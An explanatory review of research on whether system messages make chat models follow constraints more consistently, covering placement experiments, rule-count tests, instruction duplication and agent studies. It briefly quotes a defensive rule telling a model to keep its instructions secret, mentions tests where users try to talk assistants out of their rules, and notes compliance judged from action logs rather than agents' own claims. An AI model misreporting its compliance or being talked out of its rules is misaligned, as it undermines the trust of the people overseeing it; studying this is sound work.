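# Do system messages make chat models more consistent and better at following constraints?

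## What a system message is and how its effect can be measured

A system message, often called a system prompt, is text that a developer sends to a chat-based language model separately from the user's messages to govern the whole conversation. It usually holds standing instructions, such as the assistant's job, its tone, the subjects it should avoid and the format of its answers. The user message normally carries the request itself. Common advice is that leaving out the system message makes answers less consistent and more likely to break constraints such as a word limit or a banned word. Testing this takes some care because a system message can add instructions, put them in a different role, move them to a different place in the input and give the model a persona, all at once.

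### Roles and the chat template

Developers send a chat model a list of messages through an application programming interface (API), and each message is tagged with a role. The usual roles are system, user and assistant, and the assistant role is for the model's own replies. A short request might contain the system message "You are a Computer Science tutor. Answer clearly." and, as the user message, a request for an explanation of recursion with an example.

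A chat template, a fixed format belonging to the model, turns the list of messages into the single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes. For the request above, a typical template writes a marker that opens a system turn, then the tutor text, then a closing marker. It wraps the question about recursion in the same way, with a marker for the user's turn. The template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates its answer by adding tokens after it.

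After this step, the system message is ordinary text near the start of the input, set off by its own markers. The template does not force the model to follow it. Any special weight it has comes from training. Developers fine-tune the model on conversations with system messages and may also train it to prioritize them over user messages.

Templates vary between models, and some have no system role. In *System Message Generation for User Preferences using Open-Source Models*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2025) had to modify the template of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it before training it on system messages, because it had no such role. With other models, a system message may be present even when the developer supplies none, because some templates insert a default and commercial providers may place their own hidden instructions ahead of the developer's. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position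 is Power*, tested six commercial models and could set only the developer's layer of instructions.

### Guidance for developers

The big providers accept the text in different ways. Google's Gemini API has a field for system instructions. Anthropic's has a top-level field and also accepts system-role messages partway through a conversation, according to Real Python's *system prompt*, a reference entry on a programming tutorial site. OpenAI's terminology often causes confusion. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, reserves "system message" for OpenAI's own rules. Those rules rank above developer messages, which rank above user messages. Most other writers call the developer's text a system message whichever role carries it.

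Jeong and colleagues drew partly on documentation from OpenAI and the model company Cohere to sort the contents of system messages into eight kinds: the model's role, content that the answer must include, the task, how to do it, style, background information, tools and output format. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service suggests more defensive wording. Neumann and colleagues quote a sample in which the model must decline to discuss its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

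Practitioners mostly divide material between the system and user messages by how often it changes. hamel.dev's *What should go in the system prompt vs. the user prompt?* (2025) recommends the system message for role definitions, behavioural limits and format requirements that hold across all requests, and the user message for the task, its examples and the documents to process. When the choice is unclear, it recommends the user message because instructions there are more portable between models and easier to debug. It gives testing priority over these recommendations, advising developers to move instructions between the two messages and measure which placement works better for their own model and task.

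### The claim that omission does harm

Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) state this advice much more firmly in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*. A code smell is a recurring habit in source code that lowers quality without being an outright bug. Their catalogue lists five smells in programs that call language models, including "No System Message". They write that omitting the message "reduces consistency and adherence to constraints". They add that outputs become more generic and harder to control, so developers often need more attempts or longer prompts to get adequate results. They recommend always including a clear system message.

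Mahmoudi and colleagues then searched 200 open-source Python projects with a program that inspects source code without running it. It flagged the omission in 69 projects, or 34.5%. In a manual check of 21 of its alerts, 18 were correct. These figures show how common the omission is but not whether it does any damage, which the researchers left to future work.

The claim came from a search of the literature and practitioner guidance. The catalogue includes only smells supported by more than five sources, and this one has six: two academic papers, a company blog post, documentation from OpenAI and from Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models), and a question on the programming forum Stack Overflow. The catalogue's column for primary empirical data, such as code changes and repositories, is empty for this smell.

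Neither academic paper's experiments test the claim. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned models on different data and scored them from 1 to 5 on a benchmark that supplies a system message with every question. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B-instruct scored 3.98 after training on data without system messages, 3.89 after training with a generic "You are a helpful AI assistant" in each example, and 4.21 after training with tailored system messages and newly written answers. The corresponding scores for Microsoft's Phi-4 were 4.26, 4.23 and 4.54. Tailored training data therefore helped models use system messages, but the benchmark did not measure how a finished model performs without one.

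Another result in the same paper comes closer to measuring the system message's effect. Jeong and colleagues had three models write new answers using a generated system message, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether these suited the user's question better than the answers already in the datasets. GPT-4o judged the new answers better between 44.5% and 80.3% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. But the old and new answers had different authors as well as different prompts, so the result can't be attributed to the system message alone.

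Neumann and colleagues studied bias by telling each model, in either the system message or the user message, that it was dealing with a member of one of 50 demographic groups, then asking it to describe all 50. For each group described, they measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across audiences. The average gap was larger when the information was in the system message for five of the six models, by as much as 0.335 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o-mini showed almost no difference (−0.003). This is decent evidence that putting information in the system message instead of the user message can change what a model writes, though the stronger effect here was an unwanted one. But every condition included some system message, and they did not score the answers for compliance with a constraint.

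*Everything System Messages*, the PromptHub blog post that Mahmoudi and colleagues cite for the extra attempts and longer prompts, compares pairs of outputs. Its author judged the differences by eye and did not count attempts or score constraints. With context in the system message, advice on writing for search engines was more detailed and more professional in tone; without any context, it covered a broader list of considerations. A second pair moved the context from the system message to the user message, and a third compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. PromptHub sells the tool it used for these comparisons. Each version had only one output, so random variation could also account for much of what the author noticed.

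*LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), a longer follow-up, extended the search to 692 projects and found the omission in 175 of them, or 25.3%. In a more thorough test of the detector, it found 16 of the 17 real omissions in a hand-labelled sample and raised no false alarms. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues acknowledge that the detector inspects one file at a time, so some flagged projects may set their system message in another file. The follow-up repeats the claim about consistency and constraints in the same words and adds no experiment on the effect of omission. It lists four academic sources instead of two, but these are the same two papers, each listed twice. The number of practitioner sources has grown to 13, mostly through forum threads and blog posts. The follow-up softens the framing a little by presenting all its code smells as risk factors rather than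 universally harmful defects.

Research outside the catalogue has not settled the question either. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers and sorted their statements about system-level instructions by goal and by whether each paper held that such instructions advance or hinder that goal. Both views were common for stable behaviour and for task performance. Some papers reported that well-designed instructions improved accuracy, while others reported no measurable effect. The review did not pool effect sizes, so it cannot show which view has the better evidence. The papers probably disagree partly because they compare different things.

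### Four comparisons

To illustrate their remedy, Mahmoudi and colleagues add the system message about the Computer Science tutor to a bare request to explain recursion. If the answer improves, the cause might be the instruction to answer clearly, the tutor persona or the system role, and the example offers no way to separate their effects.

Comparing a system message with none is the test closest to the advice developers usually hear. Suppose the system message limits answers to 80 words. Models that receive it will stay under 80 words more often than models that do not, because the others were not given the limit. This is a content effect, meaning that it comes from adding an instruction, and the same instruction in the user message might have worked just as well. A more informative test states the limit in the user message in both conditions and adds a system message unrelated to length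 in only one. Any difference would then come from the presence of the system message, though perhaps only from that particular wording.

To find out whether the role matters, a tester has to try identical text in the system message and in the user message and compare the responses. The difference is the placement effect. Neumann and colleagues did not keep the wording identical. In the user message they wrote "I am" followed by the group, but in the system message they also instructed the model to answer in a way true to that identity, so part of the difference they found may come from the additional instruction. System text also normally comes before user text, so moving a rule from the end of the user message to the system message changes its position as well as its role. Putting the rule at the very start of the user message removes most of that problem. A clean test of placement still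 doesn't measure the effect of leaving the instructions out, which may be large even if placement makes no difference.

Persona tests add or remove a line that gives the model an identity, such as "You are a physicist", and typically check whether the answers become more accurate. They can show whether that identity helps on that kind of question, but they are weak evidence about system messages in general, because a persona can also go in the user message, and a system message need not include one. A persona also differs from a description of the audience, such as "You are talking to a physicist", though models sometimes confuse the two. In the bias experiment, some models, especially smaller ones, began answers as if they belonged to the group they had been told they were addressing.

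Lastly, a tester can have the system message require one thing and the user ask for the opposite. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) describes a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, which includes user prompts written to contradict the system message. Such a test measures which message takes priority, which is very important to a company whose customers may try to talk its assistant out of its rules, but it doesn't measure how well a model follows a rule that nobody disputes. A model might follow the system message in every conflict and still exceed an undisputed word limit as often as it would if the limit were in the user message.

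### Measures of the outcome

"Consistency and adherence to constraints" covers at least two separate quantities, and answer quality is a third. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues define reliability broadly, to include both correct outputs and stable behaviour, but a prompt can improve one without changing the other, so each needs its own measure.

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, is a widely used test of how well models follow constraints. Each request includes requirements that a short program can check, such as a minimum length, a required keyword, an output format or a ban on commas, so scoring needs no human or model as judge. *SyRuP* (2026), which presents a method for making models follow system messages more closely, adapts the test by moving these requirements into the system message and leaving the task in the user message.

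IFEval produces strict and loose scores. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks versions with the first line, the last line or the asterisks that mark emphasis removed, and counts the constraint as met if any version passes. A response that opens with "Sure, here is your summary" may fail the strict check but pass the loose one. A system message that only stops the model from adding such openings could therefore raise the strict score without changing the loose score.

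Either kind of scoring can apply to single constraints or to whole responses. Per-constraint adherence is the share of all constraints that the responses meet. The perfect-response rate is the share of responses that meet every constraint. Suppose 100 responses have three constraints each, and 270 of the 300 checks succeed. Per-constraint adherence is 90%, but the perfect-response rate could range from 70%, if the 30 failures fall in 30 different responses, to 90%, if they fall in only ten. If failures are independent and each constraint is met with probability *p*, a response with *k* constraints is perfect with probability *p*^*k*, which here is 0.9³, or about 73%.

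The gap between per-constraint adherence and the perfect-response rate widens as the number of constraints grows. With ten independent constraints, raising per-constraint adherence from 90% to 95% raises the perfect-response rate from about 35% to about 60%. The same improvement is five percentage points on one measure and about 25 on the other, so the results of two studies that report different measures may look more different than they are.

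Code cannot check some of the instructions that developers put in system messages, such as to be suitably polite or to stay within an assigned subject, because they call for judgement. *SysBench* (2024) pairs each of 500 system messages from real usage logs with five rounds of conversation and provides a checklist for every user instruction. A language model then judges each response against its checklist. This method covers more realistic constraints than IFEval does, but the judging model can make errors.

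Run-to-run consistency is how alike a model's outputs are when a tester submits the same input several times. It is independent of adherence, since a model that exceeds the word limit on every attempt can still be consistent. To measure consistency, a tester needs repeated samples and must account for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Neumann and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make outputs repeatable, which suits a comparison of placements but suppresses the variation that a consistency test measures.

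Answer accuracy is the share of questions with a known solution that the model answers correctly. It can fall as adherence rises. For example, if a system message limits a model to one sentence, the model may always comply but leave out the steps it needs to solve a hard arithmetic problem.

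## The same instruction placed in the system message or the user message

Experiments that move an instruction between the system message and the user message, without rewording or contradicting it, do not support a general preference for the system message. Models released in 2024 usually followed constraints less well in the system message than at the start of the user message. With newer models, the better placement depends on the model, and the differences are mostly under ten percentage points.

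### Short lists of constraints

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared the two placements directly using IFEval, whose constraints a program can check. An IFEval request normally mixes its constraints with the task. One example asks for a résumé for a man named Matthias Algiers, with key abilities in capital letters, fewer than ten words in capitals and double quotation marks around the whole response. Mu and colleagues had GPT-4o split each request into a base task and its constraints, at most three per request, and checked some of the splits by hand.

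System-IFEval puts the constraints in the system message and the task in the user message. IFEval-Separated puts the same constraint text at the start of the user message, immediately before the task. The constraints come before the task in both versions, so the comparison changes which message contains them but not their order.

The table gives the perfect-response rate under strict scoring, in percent. The last two columns show the system score minus the user score, first for whole responses and then for single constraints.

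| Model | System message | User message | Difference, whole responses | Difference, single constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 84.3 | −6.2 | −4.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0 | 79.4 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.8 | 83.8 | −11.0 | −7.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.0 | 86.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.9 | 92.1 | −4.2 | −2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 77.9 | −11.3 | −7.8 |

No model followed the constraints better when they were in the system message rather than the user message, and scores for whole responses were 5.9 points lower on average. The gaps are nearly the same under loose scoring, which does not penalize chatty openings, so those openings do not explain the loss. GPT-4o's gap grows from 6.2 to 6.6 points, and DeepSeek V3's from 11.0 to 11.7.

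Some of these gaps could be due to chance. Mu and colleagues give no intervals for the comparison, but elsewhere they report a 95% interval of 62.3 to 70.9 around Llama 3.1 8B's score of 66.6, which is consistent with a test of about 460 requests. With two independent samples of that size, the margin on a difference would be about six points for Llama 3.1 8B, five for GPT-4o and four for Llama 3.3 70B. The two 11-point gaps are well above their margins. The gaps for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B only just exceed theirs, and the other two gaps fall within theirs. The real margins are probably a little narrower, because each model answered the same requests in both versions.

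Mu and colleagues conclude that a model that follows precise instructions well in user messages will not necessarily do so in system messages. They suggest that Gemini 1.5 Pro may have had more training on system messages, though Google has not published the details. One of their own fine-tuned models followed the constraints better when they were in the system message than in the user message, which fits this explanation.

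Gaps of this size can appear only when a model sometimes misses the constraints. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) mainly studied conflicts between system and user messages, but they first measured how well eight models followed a single constraint with no conflicting instruction. The constraints were simple, such as replying in the structured data format JSON or using bulleted lists, and a program checked each response. In one condition, the constraint was in the system message and the task was in the user message. In the other, both were in the user message and there was no system message.

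All eight models met the constraint at least 94% of the time in both conditions, so the two placements could differ by no more than six points. This includes Llama 3.1 8B, which had an 11-point gap on System-IFEval. That test uses different constraints, and a response can fail by missing any one of three. For a single easy format rule, a developer using one of these models has little to gain from choosing one message over the other. The high scores without a system message also suggest that models don't ignore simple constraints when it is left out.

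### Up to 160 rules at once

Developers' system messages can be much longer than the ones in these tests. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) asked five newer models to write a short essay on a harmless topic while following 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules at once. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and two open-weight Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

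Every prompt, whatever its number of rules, included the same five: a word range, a required first word, a required closing sentence, a fixed number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The remaining rules required or banned particular words, and a program checked all of them. Eliav wrote the rules in four formats (markdown, plain text, prose and a table) and put them either in the system message or, with the system message empty, at the start of the user message. The rules came before the essay task in both placements. Eliav ran twenty trials of every combination, for a total of 960 calls per model.

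The number of rules had a far larger effect than their placement. The next table gives the perfect-response rate in percent. Eliav pooled the formats and placements, so each figure covers 160 responses.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
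| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At 80 rules, only four of the 800 responses were perfect. The larger number of rules alone doesn't explain so steep a drop. If Claude Haiku had kept the per-rule reliability it showed with 10 rules, and failures were independent, 0.85⁸, or about 27%, of its responses at 80 rules would have been perfect. None were, even though the added word rules are easier than the five fixed ones.

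No response followed all the rules when there were 160, so Eliav compared placements at that count by the share of rules met. Moving the rules from the system message to the user message raised that share by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku, or about 11 more rules per response, and by 5.1 points for Qwen 35B. It lowered the share by 1.8 points for Qwen 27B and 8.7 for Gemini Flash, and had no clear effect for Claude Sonnet 5.

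Eliav treats every difference except Sonnet 5's as statistically reliable because the 95% intervals for the two placements do not overlap. Those intervals appear to count every rule check as an independent trial. Each placement had 80 responses at this rule count, for a total of 12,800 checks. At 80% adherence, for example, 12,800 independent checks would give a margin of about ±0.7 points, narrow enough to separate two placements only 1.8 points apart. If each of the 80 responses were instead scored as a single pass or fail, the margin would be almost ±9 points, and Qwen 27B's two intervals would overlap heavily.

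Checks within one response are correlated, because an essay that stops early misses many required words at once. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of checks per response and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 160 checks and a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is about nine times as large. The margin on the difference between placements then grows from about ±1 point to about ±3, which is larger than the difference for Qwen 27B. With a correlation of 0.2, the margin reaches about ±5.6 points and also exceeds Qwen 35B's gain. Claude Haiku's gain is the best supported of the four differences.

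Gemini Flash had the largest difference, but when 40 or more rules were written as prose or a table, its visible response often contained no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules. At 80 rules, its adherence was 10.7 points lower with prose than with plain text, and 15.0 points lower with a table. No other model lost more than about 2.5 points from either format.

Eliav scored these responses as failures and reports them by format but not by placement, so their share of the 8.7-point drop is unclear and could be all of it. Across 80 responses, a drop of that size equals about seven responses that break every rule, or 14 that break half of them. After Eliav's check for faulty output, 29 responses in the whole experiment remained unrecoverable, an unspecified number of them from Gemini. Fitted curves also hint at the fault's role, putting Gemini's steepest decline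 at about 82 rules with the system message and about 46 with the user message, close to where the fault begins. The user placement may have made the fault more common, but that would be a different problem from Gemini processing every rule and giving less weight to those in the user message.

Using markdown instead of plain text had no consistent effect on most of the models. Qwen 35B was an exception, with adherence 4.8 points lower in markdown at 160 rules. In four of the five models, placing the rules in the system message or the user message made at least as much difference as format, but the model's maker and size didn't predict which placement worked better. The better placement differed even between the two Qwen models. Eliav recommends testing both placements, as does hamel.dev.

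### Before or after the question

In *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, Lavrenko (2026) varied both the role that carried an instruction and its position within the user message. Seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered 300 multiple-choice medical questions. The instruction was to write eight steps under separate headings, without choosing an answer before the third step: the facts, their implications, a provisional answer, the best alternative, the decisive distinction between the two, what would change the answer, a reconsideration and a final answer.

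Lavrenko put this instruction in the system message, before the question, after the question, or in any combination of the three. A condition without the instruction brought the total to eight. Each model answered every question once per condition at temperature zero, for 2,100 scheduled responses per condition and 16,800 in total. A program then checked whether each response completed all eight steps by looking for the headings and, for most steps, testing the content.

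| Where the instruction appears | Copies | All eight steps (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | – | 60.90 |
| System message | 1 | 88.81 | 60.38 |
| Before the question | 1 | 92.57 | 59.62 |
| After the question | 1 | 89.29 | 60.62 |
| System and before | 2 | 91.52 | 60.33 |
| System and after | 2 | 94.52 | 60.62 |
| Before and after | 2 | 93.48 | 59.67 |
| All three places | 3 | 93.24 | 60.14 |

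The best test of the role is the system message against the position before the question, since the instruction precedes the question in both. All eight steps appeared in 88.81% of responses with the system message and 92.57% with the instruction before the question, or 1,865 and 1,944 of the 2,100. The gap is 3.76 percentage points. If every response were an independent trial, the standard error of the gap would be

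√(0.8881 × 0.1119 / 2,100 + 0.9257 × 0.0743 / 2,100) ≈ 0.0089,

or 0.89 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 3.76 ± 1.75, or about 2.0 to 5.5 points.

This interval is approximate because the 2,100 responses in each condition come from seven models answering the same 300 questions. A question that leads one model to skip a step may do the same to the others. If so, the responses carry less information than answers to 2,100 separate questions would, and the interval should be wider. But each model answered the same questions in both conditions, so differences in difficulty partly cancel out, which should make the interval narrower.

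Lavrenko dealt with this by resampling whole questions in the main analysis, which compared one copy with two. The resampled margin was about ±0.83 points, while the simple formula would give ±0.96. The rough interval for the placement gap is therefore probably close to the right width, though it applies only to these seven models and this one instruction.

Position within the user message mattered about as much as the role. With the instruction after the question, 89.29% of responses were complete, 3.28 points fewer than with the instruction before it. Moving the instruction from the end of the user message to the system message would have changed the rate very little, to 88.81%, because the earlier position would have helped and the system role would have hurt by similar amounts. A developer who compared only those two placements might have wrongly decided that the role was irrelevant.

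The system message produced the weaker result because of what the sections contained, not because sections were missing. Responses contained an average of 7.94 of the eight sections with the instruction in the system message and 7.91 with it before the question in the user message. The difference in content was small on average, but one inadequate step makes a whole response incomplete.

Lavrenko found no significant effect of placement or number of copies on accuracy, which was between 59.6% and 60.9% in all eight conditions and highest with no instruction. In this task, a developer could choose a placement that produces more complete responses without expecting better diagnoses.

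### A second copy of the instruction

Repeating the instruction helped modestly. Going from one copy to two raised the average share of complete responses from 90.22% to 93.17%, a gain of 2.95 points (interval 2.14 to 3.79), and cut failures by 30.2%. Adding a third copy didn't improve the results further.

The benefit of repeating the instruction depended heavily on where the second copy went. When the instruction was in the system message, adding a copy after the question raised completion by 5.7 points, from 88.81% to 94.52%, the best result of any condition. The same addition gained only 0.9 points when the original instruction came before the question. With an instruction before the question and a second copy in the system message, completion was slightly lower than without the second copy (91.52% versus 92.57%), but the difference is within the noise. A short reminder at the end of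 the user message looks worth testing for developers who have to keep a procedure in the system message.

Models also broke the rule against choosing an answer too early more often with more copies, in 1.52% of completed responses with one copy, 2.30% with two and 3.12% with three. Accuracy was the same with one copy as with two, at 3,793 correct answers out of 6,300.

Many of the gains would also be hard for a reader to notice. Lavrenko took 30 pairs of responses in which the program had failed the one-copy version and passed the two-copy version, then judged them without knowing which was which. Lavrenko preferred the two-copy response in ten pairs, never preferred the other, and rated 20 pairs as ties. The target, set in advance, was 28 confirmations, so the audit did not support using the program's scores as a measure of quality that people can see. The audit was small, and its only judge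 was not a clinician.

Lavrenko argues that explicit steps matter more when another program reads the response, and tested this with Answer Engineering, software that looks for particular steps in a model's reasoning and edits the text. Its rules were written for sudden sensorineural hearing loss. In 1,000 cases of that condition, adding a trailing copy of the instruction raised the share of responses containing the word "steroid" from 84.2% to 97.1%. Steroids are the appropriate treatment, but the test did not check the dose or anything else about the advice. In 1,000 cases of conductive hearing loss, a similar condition that the rules were not written for, the extra copy lowered the share of responses that stayed with the right diagnosis from 78.6% to 73.8%.

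### Agents and spoken replies

*SCOPE* (2025) presents a method for improving the prompts of AI agents by adding guidelines to them. On GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer with the help of tools, the guidelines worked better in the system message than in the user message. Accuracy was 32.73% without them, 41.21% with them in the user message and 46.06% with them in the system message. Splitting them, with broad strategy in the system message and tactical advice in the user message, gave only 35.76%.

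These percentages are consistent with a set of 165 questions, in which case the system message's lead over the user message would be eight questions. The 95% margin of error on that lead is roughly ±11 points, more than twice the lead itself. The experiment also measured success at the task, not adherence to the guidelines. With the guidelines in the user message, agents made fewer errors (1,000 against 1,461) and hit the step limit less often (130 times against 227). The researchers hypothesize that agents followed guidelines in the user message too strictly and gave up early, while guidelines in the system message left them freer to explore. If they are right, closer adherence produced worse answers in this experiment.

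Spoken replies show a much larger effect in the opposite direction. *Style Amnesia* (2025) describes tests of speaking models given instructions about how they should sound. Moving an instruction to speak sadly from the user message to the system message lowered first-turn adherence by about 30% for GPT-4o, 50% for GPT-4o mini and 20% for the open model Step-Audio 2 mini. When instructions about speaking speed were in the system message, the models did little better than chance. The researchers put the instructions in the user message for their other experiments so that the models would follow them. GPT-4o mini had lost only 2.4 points on System-IFEval, so results from text may not apply to other kinds of output.

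Much of the research on placement in agents concerns instructions that contradict each other, and the system message does not always have the advantage there either. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found in *Position, Role or Label?* that, in tool and file-writing tasks, models followed a policy over a conflicting instruction less often when the policy was in the system message than when the same text was sent first as a labelled user message.

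### Position compared with wording

These differences would matter less if rewriting an instruction changed adherence more than moving it. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared the two in agents given instructions about method, such as opening each file individually instead of using a batch-reading tool. Shin measured compliance as the share of files the agent opened individually, using the log of its actions and not what the agent said it had done.

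In a second experiment with 192 sessions, Shin put the same instruction in the system message, the user message or a tool description, or repeated it. Compliance ranged from 26% for the tool description to 65% for repetition. Overall, position explained 8.9% of the variance in compliance and content explained 35.8%.

"Content" here means the framing of the request. Shin tested four framings: a bare request to check the files, an explicit ban on batch reading, an appeal to the authority of a senior auditor, and an urgent deadline. In the first experiment, none of the six models ever complied with the bare request. With the ban, Claude Sonnet 4 always complied and GPT-4o never did. GPT-4o reached 62% compliance with the appeal to authority, and Mistral Small reached at least 90% with any of the three additions.

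The four-to-one ratio is a rough guide at best. Shin attributes the 35.8% to the first experiment in one passage and to the second in another, so the two percentages may not describe the same sessions. Shares of variance also depend on which options a researcher tests, and an explicit ban is a much bigger change than a rewording that keeps the same meaning. The 8.9% for position covers all four placements, including the tool description, where compliance was very low. Shin gives no separate rates for the system and user messages, so the difference between those two could be smaller than 8.9% suggests. Even so, changes in framing took several models from no compliance to nearly full compliance. Moving the instruction between the system and user messages never did this in the text experiments. A developer whose agent ignores an instruction should probably try making it more explicit before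 moving it to the other message.

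## Adding a system message where there was none

Moving an instruction between messages usually changes adherence by a few percentage points. Adding new text can change it much more, for better or worse, depending on what the text asks for and whether the model can do it. Most experiments that add or remove a system message lack the control that would show whether the system role itself had any effect.

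### Separating the text from the role

To separate the content effect of a system message from its placement effect, a tester needs three conditions: no added text, the text at the start of the user message, and the same text in the system message. If *A* is adherence in each condition, then

*A*(system) − *A*(none) = [*A*(user) − *A*(none)] + [*A*(system) − *A*(user)].

The left side is the total effect of adding the system message. The first bracket on the right is the content effect, and the second is the placement effect.

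Suppose 40% of answers stay under 80 words when the prompt sets no limit, 85% do when the limit is in the user message, and 80% do when it is in the system message. Adding the limit to the user message raises the share by 45 points, and moving it to the system message lowers the share by five, which is close to the average loss that Mu and colleagues measured. A developer who compares only the system message with no limit will see a gain of 40 points and may credit the system role. The same problem arises when a system message makes answers worse, because the text might have done just as much harm in the user message. Lavrenko's medical experiment included all three conditions, though accuracy hardly differed between them.

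The baseline may itself contain a system message. Some chat templates insert a default, and some researchers deliberately use a generic line such as "You are a helpful assistant." Their results show the effect of replacing a generic message with a specific one, which may differ from the effect of adding a specific message where there was none.

### A task outline in long conversations

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares results with and without a system message on EvolIF, its benchmark of long conversations. A simulated user adds, changes and drops constraints during each conversation, and sometimes switches topic or returns to an earlier one. The constraints fall into 12 groups, such as length, format, capital letters and emotional tone. Programs check nine of the groups, and GPT-4.1 judges the other three. A conversation ends when the model fails three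 turns in a row, as if the user had lost patience.

In the main experiment, every model received a system message outlining the task requirements. To measure its effect, Jia and colleagues ran three models on 50 randomly chosen conversations with and without the message. The simulated user stated the constraints either way, so the models still received every requirement that counted towards the score.

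| Model | System message | Constraints met (%) | Perfect turns (%) | Robustness (%) | Recovery (%) | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 85.72 | 68.16 | 61.49 | 24.98 | 15.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 78.04 | 62.04 | 52.22 | 21.52 | 10.96 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | 73.48 | 55.26 | 46.27 | 16.25 | 8.94 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | No | 70.81 | 53.43 | 43.27 | 17.68 | 8.16 |
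| Llama 4 | Yes | 62.15 | 46.54 | 35.65 | 15.87 | 7.22 |
| Llama 4 | No | 65.48 | 48.70 | 37.54 | 17.41 | 7.72 |

"Constraints met" is the share of constraints that the model satisfies on each turn, averaged over all turns. "Perfect turns" is the share of turns on which it satisfies every constraint. Robustness is also a share of perfect turns, but Jia and colleagues calculate it within each conversation and then average across conversations, so long conversations count no more than short ones. Recovery measures how often a model has a perfect turn after failing the one before.

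Removing the outline affected Gemini 3 Pro most, lowering its robustness by 9.3 points and ending conversations almost five turns sooner. Multiplying the share of perfect turns by the number of turns gives about 10.7 perfect turns per conversation with the system message and 6.8 without it. Without the outline, DeepSeek V3.2's robustness fell by 3.0 points, while Llama 4's rose by 1.9. Jia and colleagues conclude that high-level guidance helps keep a model's behaviour stable, particularly in more capable models, and that the extra text seems to have hindered Llama 4.

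Part of Gemini's drop in robustness comes from the stopping rule. A conversation that ends after three failures has at most *N* − 3 perfect turns out of *N*, so ending sooner lowers the highest possible score, from 81% for 16 turns to 73% for 11. The share of constraints met is less sensitive to this problem because it gives partial credit for failed turns, and it still fell by 7.7 points.

The two smaller changes could easily be chance. Jia and colleagues give no intervals for this comparison, but in their main experiment one model's robustness differed by 2.8 points between a sample of 60 conversations and the full set of 150. Llama 4's gain is smaller than that, and DeepSeek's loss is about the same size. Three models are also too few to show that stronger models benefit more. And because no condition put the outline in the first user message, Gemini's gain may have come from the information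 in the outline rather than its placement in a system message.

### Asking a model to track its own rules

A system message can also do clear harm. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested one that required Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out, before each answer, which constraints were active and which the user had withdrawn. Varshney and Yadav had not yet trained the model for this task.

The experiment used 240 scripted conversations of four to eight turns, which produced 1,438 responses. The user added, amended and withdrew constraints, with at most three active at once, and half the conversations included an unrelated request before returning to the task. Typical constraints were a word limit, a ban on commas and a required closing phrase, all of which a program could check. The model had to put its list in a structured block at the start of the reply, and the program removed the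 block before checking the rest.

Varshney and Yadav measure persistence, the share of active constraints that a response meets, and relapse, the share of withdrawn constraints that it still follows. Relapse counts only constraints that the model would rarely satisfy by accident. A conversation succeeds only if every response meets all active constraints and shows no relapse.

| Measure | Ordinary chat (%) | Asked to write its rules (%) | Change in points (95% interval) |
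|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 79.3 | 58.7 | −20.6 (−25.3 to −16.0) |
| Relapse | 10.9 | 16.2 | +5.2 (1.4 to 9.0) |
| Successful conversations | 27.5 | 8.8 | −18.8 (−25.0 to −12.5) |

All three measures got worse, and none of the intervals includes zero. The problem the system message was supposed to fix did exist in ordinary chat, where persistence fell from 88.7% on the first turn to 77.1% on the fourth and 65.3% on the eighth. Relapse stayed between 9% and 13% with no trend. The later figures come only from the longer conversations, so they do not track one fixed set of conversations.

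Varshney and Yadav attribute the failure to the lists, which matched the true set of rules on only 0.3% of turns. The model left rules out, confused one kind of constraint with another and invented constraints from the content of the task. Its list of withdrawn rules was always empty. The prompt met neither of the conditions they had set before the experiment, which were that at least 50% of the lists be correct and that the prompt do no harm. They conclude that a program has to compile the list, because an untrained model of this size cannot supply a usable one.

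Their later tests support this explanation. When a program put a correct list of active rules at the start of every user turn, the untrained model's persistence rose from 79.5% to 89.0%. When the program also listed the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, persistence stayed about the same (88.7%), but relapse tripled from 11.0% to 33.3%. Naming a rule to forbid it apparently made the model more likely to follow it.

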